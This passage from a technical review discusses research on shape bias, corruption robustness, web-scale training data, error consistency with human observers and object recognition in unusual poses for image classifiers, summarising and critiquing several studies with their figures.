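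The classifiers identified the shape correctly in 77.9% of the pictures and the texture in 65.6% when they used AlexNet's last convolutional layer. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Guessing would give 6.25%. Shape was harder to read out from the layers that followed, so the final stages of both networks seem to discard some shape information.

These results support the warning, but they don't show that the features describe an object's overall form, because a linear classifier could also identify many shapes from pieces of outline.

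### Very large and generative models

The highest shape-bias scores of 2023 came from models much larger than ResNet-50. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) describes ViT-22B, which its developers trained on about four billion images and then on ImageNet. They tested it with the cue-conflict pictures and software of Geirhos and colleagues. The version for images 384 pixels wide had a shape bias of 87%, which was then the highest on record for a vision model but below the 96% that people score.

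*Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reported even higher scores for three models that generate pictures from text. An ordinary classifier estimates how probable each class is given the picture, while a generative classifier chooses the class whose description best accounts for the picture. Without any training for the task, Imagen had a shape bias of 99%, Stable Diffusion 93% and Parti 92%. Individual people range from 92% to 99%.

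All three are smaller than ViT-22B and learned from less data, so size alone cannot explain their scores. Two other results are evidence against shape bias simply rising with scale. In the EVA02 family of CLIP models, a version with eight billion parameters had a lower shape bias than one with five billion, although it was more accurate. And in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) found that a ResNet-50 that had learned from 100 million additional photographs had a shape bias of 21%, the same as an ordinary ResNet-50.

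### Training that starts with an infant's eyesight

Babies see blurred, faint and weakly coloured images, while networks usually train on sharp photographs from the start. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on pictures that changed as human eyesight does with age. They collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and fitted a curve to each of three abilities. At every stage of training, a program altered the pictures to match the simulated age.

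**Sharpness.** The program blurs a picture w pixels wide with a Gaussian filter of standard deviation

σ = 4 × (20/600) × w / (100 × x),

where x is visual acuity, written as a fraction. Normal adult acuity is 20/20, or 1. A person with an acuity of 20/600 must stand 20 feet away to see what others can see from 600 feet. For a picture 224 pixels wide, σ is about 9 pixels at 20/600 and 0.3 pixels at 20/20.

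**Contrast.** The program splits the picture into waves with the Fourier transform and removes every wave whose power is below

T = P × β × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1).

P is the power of the strongest wave, C is the contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1, and t is the age in months. β and λ control how strict the limit is at first and how quickly it relaxes. If β is 0.0001 and λ is 100, the program removes all waves whose power is less than a ten-thousandth of P at birth, when C = 0. At 200 months, when C = 0.9, the limit is 20 times lower.

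The program reduces colour by mixing the picture with a grey copy. At 40% colour sensitivity, the result is 40% coloured picture and 60% grey copy.

Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. When the simulated age advanced four months per pass through the photographs, shape bias rose to 70% and accuracy to 65.0%. At two months per pass, shape bias was 83% and accuracy fell by about four points. At one month per pass, shape bias reached 90%, within the human range. The method also raised shape bias in eight other architectures, including vision transformers.

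To find out which ability mattered most, Lu and colleagues trained networks with only some of the three. Maturing contrast alone gave a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for sharpness alone and 85% for all three. Each figure comes from one trained network, so small differences may be due to chance.

The order of the pictures also affected the network's shape bias. The bias was markedly lower when the experimenters shuffled the simulated ages, so that the network received the same kinds of altered pictures in random order.

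IllusionBench consists of scenes whose contents are arranged to form an abstract shape. The network with the highest shape bias named 36% of the shapes, compared with 14% for one trained on stylized pictures and 9% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

Robustness to corruption also improved. Lu and colleagues applied 16 corruptions, four each of noise, blur, weather and loss of image quality. At high severities, the network that matured at two months per pass was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network on noise, blur and weather, and three to four times as accurate on loss of quality. Maturing contrast again contributed most to the improvement.

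Lu and colleagues attribute the improved robustness to the shift towards shape. But the network also spent much of its training on degraded pictures, which could explain the improvement instead. Training on blur could help with blur even if the network's preference for shape stayed the same.

### Separating stylization from shape

In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the two explanations. Stylized pictures make texture useless for predicting the label, but they also make the training set much more varied. Edge maps, which are white outlines on black, remove texture without adding this variety.

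The experiments used 20 ImageNet classes and ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50. Each network was trained in two stages, first on one kind of altered picture and then on altered pictures and ordinary photographs together. All the networks finished with about 87% accuracy on clean photographs, so differences in general accuracy cannot explain the results.

In 100 of the original cue-conflict pictures, both the shape and the texture belonged to the 20 classes. The table gives the number of answers that matched each cue, the resulting shape bias, and the average accuracy on ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions.

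| Altered pictures in training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy on corrupted pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22 | 64.7 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75 | 62.0 |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 94 | 77.6 |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 93 | 71.6 |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63 | 79.0 |

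Training on edge maps greatly increased shape bias but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted pictures. Every kind of training that included stylization raised that accuracy, by about 7 to 14 points. The most robust network was trained on stylized edge maps blended with photographs, and it gave only 22 answers by shape.

Mummadi and colleagues measure shape bias by the number of answers that match the shape, which puts the edge-map network (46) ahead of the stylized one (34). The usual ratio reverses this order because the stylized network almost never answered by texture. Their conclusion does not depend on this order, because by either measure edge maps raised shape bias without improving robustness, and the blended pictures gave slightly better robustness than stylized photographs but a lower shape bias.

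A hundred pictures is a small sample, but ResNet-50 showed the same pattern. Its accuracy on corrupted pictures was 58.0% with ordinary training, 52.2% with training on edge maps and 78.2% with training on stylized photographs. Two other architectures gave similar results.

Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylization works as a strong form of data augmentation, and that the higher shape bias is mostly a by-product. Styles taken from other training photographs worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings. Some natural detail does seem necessary, because stylized edge maps alone helped less than the blend.

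In another experiment, they took a network trained on ordinary photographs and adjusted only the scale and offset in its normalization steps. Adjusting them on blurred pictures raised accuracy on blur from 43% to 77%, and adjusting them on stylized pictures raised the number of answers by shape from 63 to 130 out of 400. The filters did not change, so the ordinary network must already have contained useful features that it gave little weight. This agrees with what Hermann and colleagues found when they read out shape from frozen networks.

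### 48 versions of ResNet-50

Gavrikov and Keuper looked for a general relationship between such biases and performance on unfamiliar pictures. They compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that had been trained in different ways, all without photographs from outside ImageNet.

| Training of ResNet-50, all figures in % | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newer recipe from the torchvision library | 17 | 80.3 | 50.0 |
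| Original recipe | 21 | 76.2 | 41.1 |
| AugMix | 30 | 77.5 | 50.8 |
| Added noise | 51 | 67.2 | 44.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 52 | 75.8 | 59.5 |
| Strongest adversarial training | 72 | 54.5 | 28.8 |
| Stylized pictures only | 81 | 60.2 | 39.8 |

The newer recipe gave a lower shape bias than the original, but its accuracy on corrupted pictures was nine points higher. Added noise and DeepAugment combined with AugMix gave almost the same shape bias, but their accuracies on corrupted pictures differed by 15 points.

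Across all 48 networks, those with a higher shape bias were usually less accurate on ordinary photographs. Hermann and colleagues had found the opposite among their 16 architectures. The two results are compatible because a better architecture can use both shape and texture better, while changing how one architecture is trained often makes it use shape better but texture worse.

Gavrikov and Keuper analysed adversarially trained networks separately because they followed a different pattern, usually performing best at a moderate shape bias. Among the other networks, shape bias had no significant correlation with performance on robustness tests, which included ImageNet-C. But it correlated moderately with accuracy on images in other styles, such as sketches, paintings and stylized photographs.

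They also measured how much accuracy each network kept when a filter left only coarse or only fine detail. Overall, reliance on coarse detail did not correlate meaningfully with most kinds of performance, although it predicted better resistance to adversarial attacks. Networks that could use some fine detail did better on everything except adversarial attacks, but the benefit levelled off quickly. Even the network that made the most use of fine detail recognised only about 9% of pictures from fine detail alone.

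None of these biases predicted performance on all the tests. The results are correlations within a single architecture, so shape bias could still help under particular conditions or in combination with other properties.

### Why shape bias and robustness often rise together

Shape bias and robustness rose together in the developmental study, in most of the networks that Mummadi and colleagues trained with stylization, and in ViT-22B. ViT-22B labelled 83.7% of ImageNet-C images correctly, compared with 70.1% for a smaller vision transformer. In each case, other changes to the training or the model could explain the improvement. ViT-22B was far larger, for example, and its most robust version was not the one with the reported shape bias of 87%.

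The edge-map experiment is stronger evidence on whether shape bias causes robustness, because it raised shape bias without adding varied styles. It suggests that a preference for shape is not enough to make a network robust to corruption, probably because noise and blur damage outlines as well as textures.

Some reported increases in shape bias may not be reliable. In *BiasBed*, Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues (2022) used strict statistical rules to test methods for reducing texture bias. They found that some had no significant effect, and that some gave quite different results from one training run to the next.

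Relying on shape should help more when a picture keeps an object's outline but replaces its surface, as a sketch does. Gavrikov and Keuper found a correlation for such pictures that fits this, and Hermann and colleagues measured an improvement on sketches that does too. But most of that improvement came with the first step, colour distortion, which raised accuracy on sketches from 22.4% to 28.1%. Between the network with added noise and the one trained longest, shape bias rose from 36% to 62%, while accuracy on sketches rose by less than one percentage point.

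## Web-scale training and corruptions, from 2021

Raising a network's shape bias did not reliably make it more robust to corruption. Training on many more images looked more promising. By 2021 several groups had trained models on hundreds of millions of web images, and some of these models were about as accurate as people on distorted images that earlier networks handled badly. Researchers disagree about what this shows, because the web images may already contain the distortions used in the tests.

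### Seventeen tests

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with people on 17 sets of altered pictures. Twelve sets came from the group's 2018 study and included uniform noise, blur, low contrast and quarter turns. The other five were sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, stylized photographs and the pictures with conflicting shape and texture.

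In the 2018 experiments, different participants saw different pictures, so the results could not show whether people and networks failed on the same ones. The group therefore repeated the twelve experiments, giving the same pictures to several people. The procedure was otherwise much the same. The full dataset has 85,120 answers from 90 people, including earlier data for three of the other sets.

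The table shows some of the models. The last column measures how far a model and a person fail on the same pictures.

| Model | Training images | Average accuracy (%) | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 43.4 | 0.165 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9 | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50, Big Transfer | 14 million | 65.4 | 0.240 |
| ResNet-50, SWSL | 940 million | 67.7 | 0.211 |
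| CLIP, with a vision transformer | 400 million | 70.8 | 0.281 |
| Large vision transformer | 14 million | 73.3 | 0.206 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9 | 0.169 |

(Big Transfer, SWSL and Noisy Student are methods for training on larger collections. The averages leave out the easiest version of each distortion, and versions so strong that people scored below 20%.)

CLIP came close to human accuracy, the large transformer slightly exceeded it, and Noisy Student exceeded it by a wide margin. People saw each picture for only a fifth of a second and might have done better with more time. The tests also did not include objects rotated in three dimensions, and later results on unusual poses qualify the claim that the gap has closed.

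Across all 52 models, training on more than ImageNet predicted higher accuracy, while using a transformer instead of a CNN made no significant difference by itself. The number of images only partly explains the improvement. ResNet-50 gained 9.5 points with 14 million images and only 2.3 more with 940 million, although the training methods also differed.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues found a similarly modest effect in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They tested 36 models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, on six kinds of altered pictures, including ImageNet-C. They measured the share of correctly labelled pictures that a model mislabelled after the change. On average, this share fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training images and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size. These effects overlap,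 because larger models usually had more training data. The largest DINOv2 model, trained on a carefully selected collection, had the lowest share (10.3%). Some models trained on about 155 times as many images did slightly worse.

### Error consistency

Two observers can be equally accurate but fail on different pictures. Error consistency measures how much their errors overlap, beyond the overlap expected by chance from their accuracies alone.

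Let p₁ and p₂ be the two accuracies. If the observers' errors are unrelated, both will be right on a share p₁ × p₂ of the pictures and both will be wrong on a share (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂). Their expected agreement is therefore

e = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂).

If they actually agree on a share o, their error consistency is

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e).

Statisticians call this Cohen's kappa. It is 1 if the observers get exactly the same pictures wrong, 0 if they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often than that.

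Suppose two observers are each 80% accurate. By chance, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the pictures. If they agree on 80%, κ is 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375. In a set of 100 pictures, each makes 20 errors. They would share 4 of these errors by chance, but here they share 10.

A person and a network agree on an image if both label it correctly or both label it incorrectly, even if their wrong labels differ. For example, they agree if the person labels a blurred cat "dog" and the network labels it "boat".

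Of the 52 models, CLIP had the highest error consistency with people, at 0.281, but this was well below the level between two people. Noisy Student, the most accurate model, had a lower error consistency than an ordinary ResNet-50. A model could therefore reach human-level accuracy and still make its errors on different pictures than people did.

On the sets of sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, shape–texture conflict images and blurred images, people were more robust than the models, and more accurate models made more human-like errors. On sketches, CLIP and some other models trained on large collections agreed more with people than with standard networks. On the other twelve sets, where models exceeded human accuracy, more robust models were no more consistent with people.

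κ may be low partly because Noisy Student and humans differ in accuracy. Two observers with different accuracies cannot err on exactly the same pictures, so their κ cannot reach 1. With Noisy Student's average accuracy and a human average slightly below 73%, the maximum would be about 0.7. The observed κ is only 0.169, so the difference in accuracy is unlikely to be the main explanation.

The models also agreed strongly with one another. On sketches, κ was 0.74 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, but only 0.44 between ResNet-50 and a copy trained on Stylized-ImageNet. On edge drawings, the values were 0.68 and 0.10. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that different architectures learn the same shortcuts from the same pictures. Silhouettes fit this explanation less well, since the two values were nearly equal (0.71 and 0.67).

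They also tried to find out why CLIP was unusual. To test whether better labels were the reason, they used CLIP to relabel ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but it was no more robust than an ordinary ResNet-50. A CLIP model built on ResNet-50 instead of a transformer did poorly on most of the tests, so CLIP's training method alone was not sufficient. The combination of method and architecture seemed to matter.

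### Blur is already on the web

ImageNet has few badly degraded images but the web has many, so a web-trained model may do well on ImageNet-C because it was trained on similar images.

Geirhos and colleagues thought CLIP was unlikely to have seen many shape–texture conflict pictures or scrambled images during training, but likely to have seen more greyscale and low-contrast ones. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related ideas. They easily found examples from all four families of corruption.

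Knowing where a classifier's robustness came from matters for predicting how it will handle a type of corruption that is rare in its training data, though it is of little use to someone who only needs to classify blurry photographs.

Finding blurred pictures in a training set does not show that they caused a model's accuracy on blurred images. A direct test would remove them and retrain the model. This is hard because blur varies continuously and many ordinary photographs have some. The closest large experiments removed sketches and other artistic renditions instead.

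### Removing near-copies and removing a style

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) tested whether CLIP does well on sketches because its training data contains pictures very similar to the test images. About 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, and 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set.

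They first removed duplicates from LAION-400M, which left about 200 million pictures, and added ImageNet's training photographs. For each test picture, they used the features of a CLIP model to find the most similar ImageNet photograph, then removed every web picture that was more similar to the test picture than that photograph was. For example, if a sketch of a lighthouse had a similarity of 0.6 to its closest ImageNet photograph, they removed every web picture whose similarity to the sketch was above 0.6. The remaining collection was no closer to the test pictures than ImageNet is.

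This removed 8.3 million pictures. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 50.2% for one trained on the full set. An ordinary ImageNet network with the same accuracy on photographs would score about 14%. The same procedure for ImageNet-R, the collection of paintings, toys and other renditions, lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. Near-copies of the test pictures therefore explain a small part of CLIP's advantage.

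A year later, part of the same group reached a much less favourable conclusion in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They tried to remove all renditions, whether or not they resembled a test picture. They labelled 19,000 web pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, based mainly on whether the pictures kept fine texture. They then trained classifiers on most of these, used them to sort the rest of the collection, and kept only the pictures classified with high confidence. This left 57 million natural pictures and 16 million renditions.

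They then trained CLIP models on equally large collections with different contents:

| 57 million training pictures | Accuracy on photographs (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 36.9 | 22.0 |
| 44 million natural pictures, 13 million renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 |
| Random web pictures | 37.6 | 40.7 |

(The figures are averages over five test sets of photographs and seven of renditions.)

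Removing renditions from the training data cut accuracy on renditions by almost half but hardly changed accuracy on photographs. Some of the test sets contained pictures of the wrong kind. After the experimenters removed these, the model trained without renditions scored only 17.8% on renditions, compared with 39.6% for the model trained on random pictures. The relative loss was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images.

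The two studies removed different things. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed a web sketch of a dog if it was too similar to a test sketch of a dog, but they kept many sketches of cats, chairs and other dogs. Their removal for six test sets combined left 187 million pictures, and the later analysis found that at least 6.4% of these, more than ten million, were renditions. CLIP could still learn from them what sketches look like and combine this with what it had learned about dogs from photographs.

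The two papers' results are compatible, although their conclusions are nearly opposite. Much of CLIP's accuracy on renditions depends on having seen many other renditions, but CLIP does not need near-copies of the test pictures. Nor does all of its robustness come from renditions. On three sets of difficult or newly collected photographs, including ObjectNet, models trained only on natural pictures had about the same effective robustness as models trained on the whole web collection.

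Neither study varied noise, blur or compression. By analogy, a web-trained model would not need to train on noisy photographs of school buses to recognise a bus in one, but it might need to train on noisy photographs of other things. This seems plausible to me, but it has not been tested, and random noise differs a good deal from a change of artistic style.

### LAION-C

Li and colleagues took another approach and designed six distortions that they thought would be rare even on the web.

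| Distortion | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile of a grid with a small photograph of similar average colour |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short, slanted strokes |
| Glitched | Moves blocks sideways, separates the colours and adds horizontal lines |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares of a 14 × 14 grid |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 circles, stars and other shapes |
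| Stickers | Pastes 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs at random positions |

The researchers applied each distortion at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet validation photographs, producing 131,040 test pictures. The photographs belong to 16 broad classes, such as fish, chair and musical instrument, and the researchers removed any that showed objects from more than one class.

The study tested 58 vision models, 16 of which were included in every analysis. It also tested two multimodal language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 48,000 of the pictures. The language models received the list of classes with examples and had to answer with one class name.

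Nineteen people each classified 600 pictures in a darkened laboratory, giving 11,400 answers in total. Half of each person's pictures had one distortion and half had another. Each picture stayed on the screen for 2.5 seconds, much longer than in the earlier studies, and the participant then had two seconds to choose a class.

| Accuracy (%) | ResNet-50 | Best vision model | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Average person | Best person |
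|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 28.0 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 34.9 | 50.8 | 58.0 |
| Vertical lines | 18.8 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 43.6 | 55.3 |
| Glitched | 20.8 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 71.0 | 78.7 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 23.4 | 98.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 53.1 | 63.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 21.2 | 81.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 34.3 | 40.4 |
| Stickers | 7.0 | 53.4 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 29.1 | 35.7 |

(The best vision model is the best of the 16 for each distortion. Guessing would give 6.25%.)

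Across all six distortions, GPT-4o averaged 54.1% and Gemini 50.2%, compared with 47.0% for the average person. But the average person did better than both on the mosaic and glitched pictures. Small details sometimes misled GPT-4o. It labelled one mosaic of a fruit "butterfly" because many of the tiles showed butterflies. Both models date from 2024, so these scores may not apply to newer ones.

To check whether the LAION-C distortions make pictures impossible to recognise, Li and colleagues further trained a large vision transformer on more than 336,000 ImageNet training photographs with those distortions applied. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. At the strongest level of vertical lines, it rose from 19.4% to 90.0%.

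Most of the pictures therefore still contain enough information to identify the class, though Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be the kind of information people use. Pictures with the strongest stickers may be nearly impossible to classify, since accuracy on them reached only 14.3% after the extra training.

### How new are the distortions?

Li and colleagues give three reasons to think that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C. One is that ImageNet-C's corruptions are easy to find by searching web data. Such a search can show that blur is common, but it can't rule out other distortions among hundreds of millions of pictures. Photo mosaics and glitch art are established styles, and LAION-C's glitch program was inspired by one already published online. The web surely has some pictures like these, though probably few as extreme.

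Web-trained models do well on ImageNet-C, but their scores on LAION-C are lower and vary much more. Part of the reason is difficulty, because LAION-C's distortions were adjusted until either people or a standard vision transformer fell to chance at the strongest level. A test built this way will be hard whether or not its distortions are new, since even ordinary blur would be very hard at a high enough strength.

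The remaining evidence is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of two image collections' features in a neural network. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C, which supports the claim that LAION-C is less like web data overall. But stronger corruption can also increase the distance, and a large distance between whole collections does not rule out a few closely matching images.

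Fine-tuning on a distortion should help a model little if it has already trained on that distortion. The large transformer gained 42 points on vertical lines but only 10 on the luminance checkerboard, where it started at 88.2%. Images with vertical lines were therefore probably quite different from its earlier training images. The scores don't show whether the checkerboard images were closer to those or the model simply handled a new distortion well.

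Training methods can also give models practice that looking through the training images would not reveal. Four of the 16 vision models learned by reconstructing hidden parts of images, which Li and colleagues suggest may have helped with covered objects. These four scored highest of the 16 on stickers, but two of them scored lowest on geometric shapes.

The two benchmarks rank models in partly the same order. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, so, ignoring ties, about 83% of model pairs came in the same order on both tests. ImageNet-C is therefore still useful for judging robustness to stranger distortions, at least when comparing models that differ widely.

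### Best model against best person

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best people on challenging distortions. The table supports this for most distortions, but the best person still leads by 4.4 points on mosaics and by half a point on glitched pictures. People also beat every model at the strongest level of vertical lines.

These small differences are uncertain. About six people saw each distortion, with 300 pictures per person, so chance could easily move an individual's score by three points. Picking the highest of several scores also tends to select one that chance has raised. Chance affects the models' scores too, but much less, because each vision model labelled more than 20,000 pictures per distortion.

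The "best" person or model also varies from row to row. EVA-G, the vision model with the highest overall average (67.5%), trailed the best person on mosaics, vertical lines and glitched pictures. Its overall lead came from the other three distortions. It trailed the average person only on mosaics and, very slightly, on glitched pictures. Models have improved a great deal since ResNet-50, which averaged 19.9%.

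The results for covered objects are harder to interpret. At the strongest level, geometric shapes hide 93% of the object and stickers hide 92%, and Li and colleagues suspect that models succeed partly by using the background that remains visible. There are only 16 broad classes, so a patch of water makes "fish" or "boat" much more likely than "chair". Their suspicion is plausible because, in the composites made by Fatima and colleagues, a network lost most of its accuracy when the background was unfamiliar. Until someone tests the covered objects on backgrounds from other classes, high scores on these pictures are weak evidence that a model recognises the object itself.

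The paper's results for these two distortions are also inconsistent. In the main results, the large transformer scores 64.4% on geometric shapes and 24.6% on stickers before fine-tuning, but its scores in the breakdown by strength average about 12% and 45%. If the breakdown is right, this model did much worse than people on geometric shapes. The results for the luminance checkerboard, where the best model leads by 35 points, don't have this discrepancy.

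People can still do better than models on some partly covered images, so it would be too broad to claim that models have overtaken people on occlusion in general. Zimmerli and colleagues laid partly transparent geometric masks over photographs from ten classes and gave six people unlimited time to classify them. The participants stayed above 93% accuracy at every mask strength, while most of the five models tested often lost considerable accuracy even with the faintest mask. These masks leave the object visible under a misleading pattern, whereas the shapes in LAION-C hide most of it.

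Higher accuracy has not brought the models' errors much closer to people's. On LAION-C, error consistency between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4 according to the paper's main text, and from 0.15 to 0.45 according to a figure caption. Li and colleagues infer that the models use different strategies from those people use.

That inference is plausible, but the numbers alone are not strong evidence for it. Each picture had only one human answer, so the experiment could not measure how consistent two people would have been. Large differences in accuracy also limit κ. On the luminance checkerboard, EVA-G scored 97.2% and the average person 53.1%, so κ could not exceed about 0.06 even if the person also missed every picture that EVA-G missed.

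## Unusual poses and large models, from 2022

By 2021 some web-trained models matched people on many kinds of image distortion, but those distortions did not include rotating objects in three dimensions. The best-known result on such rotations was still from Alcorn and colleagues, who found that Inception-v3 mislabelled 97% of random poses. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) ran a similar test on much stronger networks.

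### 38 networks and 17 objects

Abbas and Deny tested about 30 three-dimensional models of objects from ImageNet classes and kept the 17 that ResNet-50 recognised at least 90% of the time when they were within 10 degrees of upright. These included a fire engine, a park bench, a cannon and a hammerhead shark. Abbas and Deny rotated each object through a full circle in two-degree steps, about one axis at a time, and rendered it on three backgrounds, two photographs of suitable scenes and a plain grey one. They left out rotations that only produce ordinary views, such as turning an upright truck to face another direction. The baseline was the 1,683 pictures of objects within 10 degrees of upright.

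All 38 networks were less accurate on the unusual poses, with drops of 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points and an average of 29.5. The drop was smallest for EfficientNet-L2, a CNN with 480 million parameters trained on 300 million images using the Noisy Student method.

These losses are far smaller than a 97% error rate would suggest, but better models explain only part of the difference. The test was also easier, because the objects stayed in the centre at a comfortable size and turned about a single axis, whereas Alcorn and colleagues varied all three angles, the distance and the position at once.

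Architecture and training objective made little difference. Networks trained on very large collections of images did much better than the rest, but a large collection was not enough. A smaller EfficientNet with 66 million parameters, trained by the same method and on the same 300 million images as EfficientNet-L2, did only about as well as many networks trained on 14 million. The SWAG networks, trained on 3.6 billion Instagram photographs, did not beat EfficientNet-L2. Noisy Student training also rotates and slants the images, while SWAG training only crops and mirrors them, so this comparison doesn't separate the effects of data and augmentation.

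A person would probably make some of EfficientNet-L2's remaining errors too. For example, a hammerhead shark looks like any other shark when its head is out of view. Other errors were stranger. The model labelled a tank "shield" and a cannon "harp" when each was turned by 90 degrees. Abbas and Deny judged the errors by eye and did not test people.

### Angle, background and size

Accuracy was lowest when the object was rotated 90 degrees and rose again for larger rotations. A likely reason is that a quarter turn often points the object's longest side at the camera or hides its most recognisable surface. A bus tipped onto its nose may show only its roof, while a bus on its back still has the outline of a bus, with the wheels on top. The accuracy curves are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it.

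Most networks recognised objects rotated within the picture plane, against an upright background, only slightly better than objects rotated out of the plane. When Abbas and Deny rotated the background along with the object, weaker networks did worse and the best ones did better. Replacing the background with plain grey also lowered most networks' accuracy on unusual poses but raised that of the best. Abbas and Deny conclude that weaker networks benefit from familiar features of an upright background, while a mismatch between background and object makes the best ones less accurate. Training on rotated pictures can't fully explain the best networks' results, since the SWAG networks showed the same pattern without such training.

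Another set of tests, all on grey backgrounds, rotated the object about all three axes at once, and the networks' accuracy fell by a further 6 to 16.5 points. When the object's size also varied, accuracy was 24.5 to 78.2 points lower than for upright objects, and the best network was 75% accurate. Abbas and Deny could barely recognise the smallest objects themselves, so some of these errors may be due to missing detail.

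A simple rule predicted most of the combined results:

accuracy with both changes = accuracy with rotation alone × accuracy with scaling alone.

A network that scores 80% on rotated objects and 70% on shrunken ones should score about 56%, the product of the two, on objects that are both rotated and shrunken. Abbas and Deny tested this rule only for rotation and size. If it held for other changes too, five changes that each left 90% accuracy would together leave 59%. Several small weaknesses could therefore cause a large drop in accuracy outside the laboratory, where pose, size, lighting and background all vary at once.

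Networks lost less accuracy on real objects. Abbas and Deny took about 10,000 frames from CO3D, a collection of videos that people made by walking around objects such as benches, toasters and bicycles. On average, networks scored 5.2 points lower on these frames than on ImageNetV2 photographs of the same classes, and four networks trained on very large collections did nearly as well on the frames as on the photographs. The result suggests that large models cope well with the views people get by walking around an object. It is little evidence of how they handle objects that have fallen over, because walking around a bench never shows it upside down.

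### Twelve random views

With only 17 objects, the results depend heavily on which objects are chosen. Objaverse, a public collection of more than 800,000 three-dimensional models, made much larger tests possible. Deitke and colleagues took about 47,000 of its objects, in 1,156 categories, and rendered each from 12 random orientations on a grey background. They tested seven CLIP models and compared each model's accuracy on a random view with the share of objects it recognised from at least one of the 12 views.

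| CLIP model | Training pictures | Random view (%) | At least one of 12 views (%) | First figure as a share of the second (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 400 million (OpenAI) | 21.4 | 43.9 | 49 |
| ViT-L/14 | 400 million (OpenAI) | 29.1 | 52.3 | 56 |
| ViT-L/14 | 400 million (LAION) | 30.6 | 50.5 | 61 |
| ViT-L/14 | 2 billion (LAION) | 32.9 | 52.1 | 63 |

Across the seven models, the two figures differed by 17.8 to 23.3 points. Deitke and colleagues use the second to estimate accuracy in a canonical pose and conclude that the models depend strongly on standard views. The estimate is generous, because a model with 12 attempts will sometimes be right by luck.

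The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the average share of the 12 views that a model recognised, counting only objects it recognised at least once. The best model in the table recognised these objects from about 63% of random directions. It failed on all 12 views of nearly half of the objects in the full set, so much of its difficulty must come from the objects themselves or from choosing among more than a thousand categories.

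### The same rotated objects for people and models

Neither test included people. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, supplied the missing comparison. They chose 51 objects from different ImageNet classes, each with a clear upright pose and a different appearance from different sides, and rendered 180 random rotations of each without a background. EfficientNet-L2 labelled all of these. For every object, the experimenters then selected

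- an upright view
- a rotated view that the network labelled correctly
- a rotated view that it labelled wrongly.

The network recognised six of the objects in all 180 rotations, which left 45 pictures in the last group and 147 in total.

Each picture came with two answers, the correct label and a wrong one taken from EfficientNet-L2's predictions. If the network had mislabelled the picture, the wrong answer was the label it had given. Otherwise it was usually the network's second choice, unless a non-specialist could hardly tell that label from the correct one. For example, the wrong answer was "warplane" for an upright airliner and "missile" for a rotated one.

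Half of the 24 participants saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150. Flickering coloured squares followed for half a second, and then the two labels appeared. Each person saw 49 pictures and never the same object in two poses. Everyone then repeated their 49 pictures with no time limit and with the labels visible from the start, taking two seconds per picture on average.

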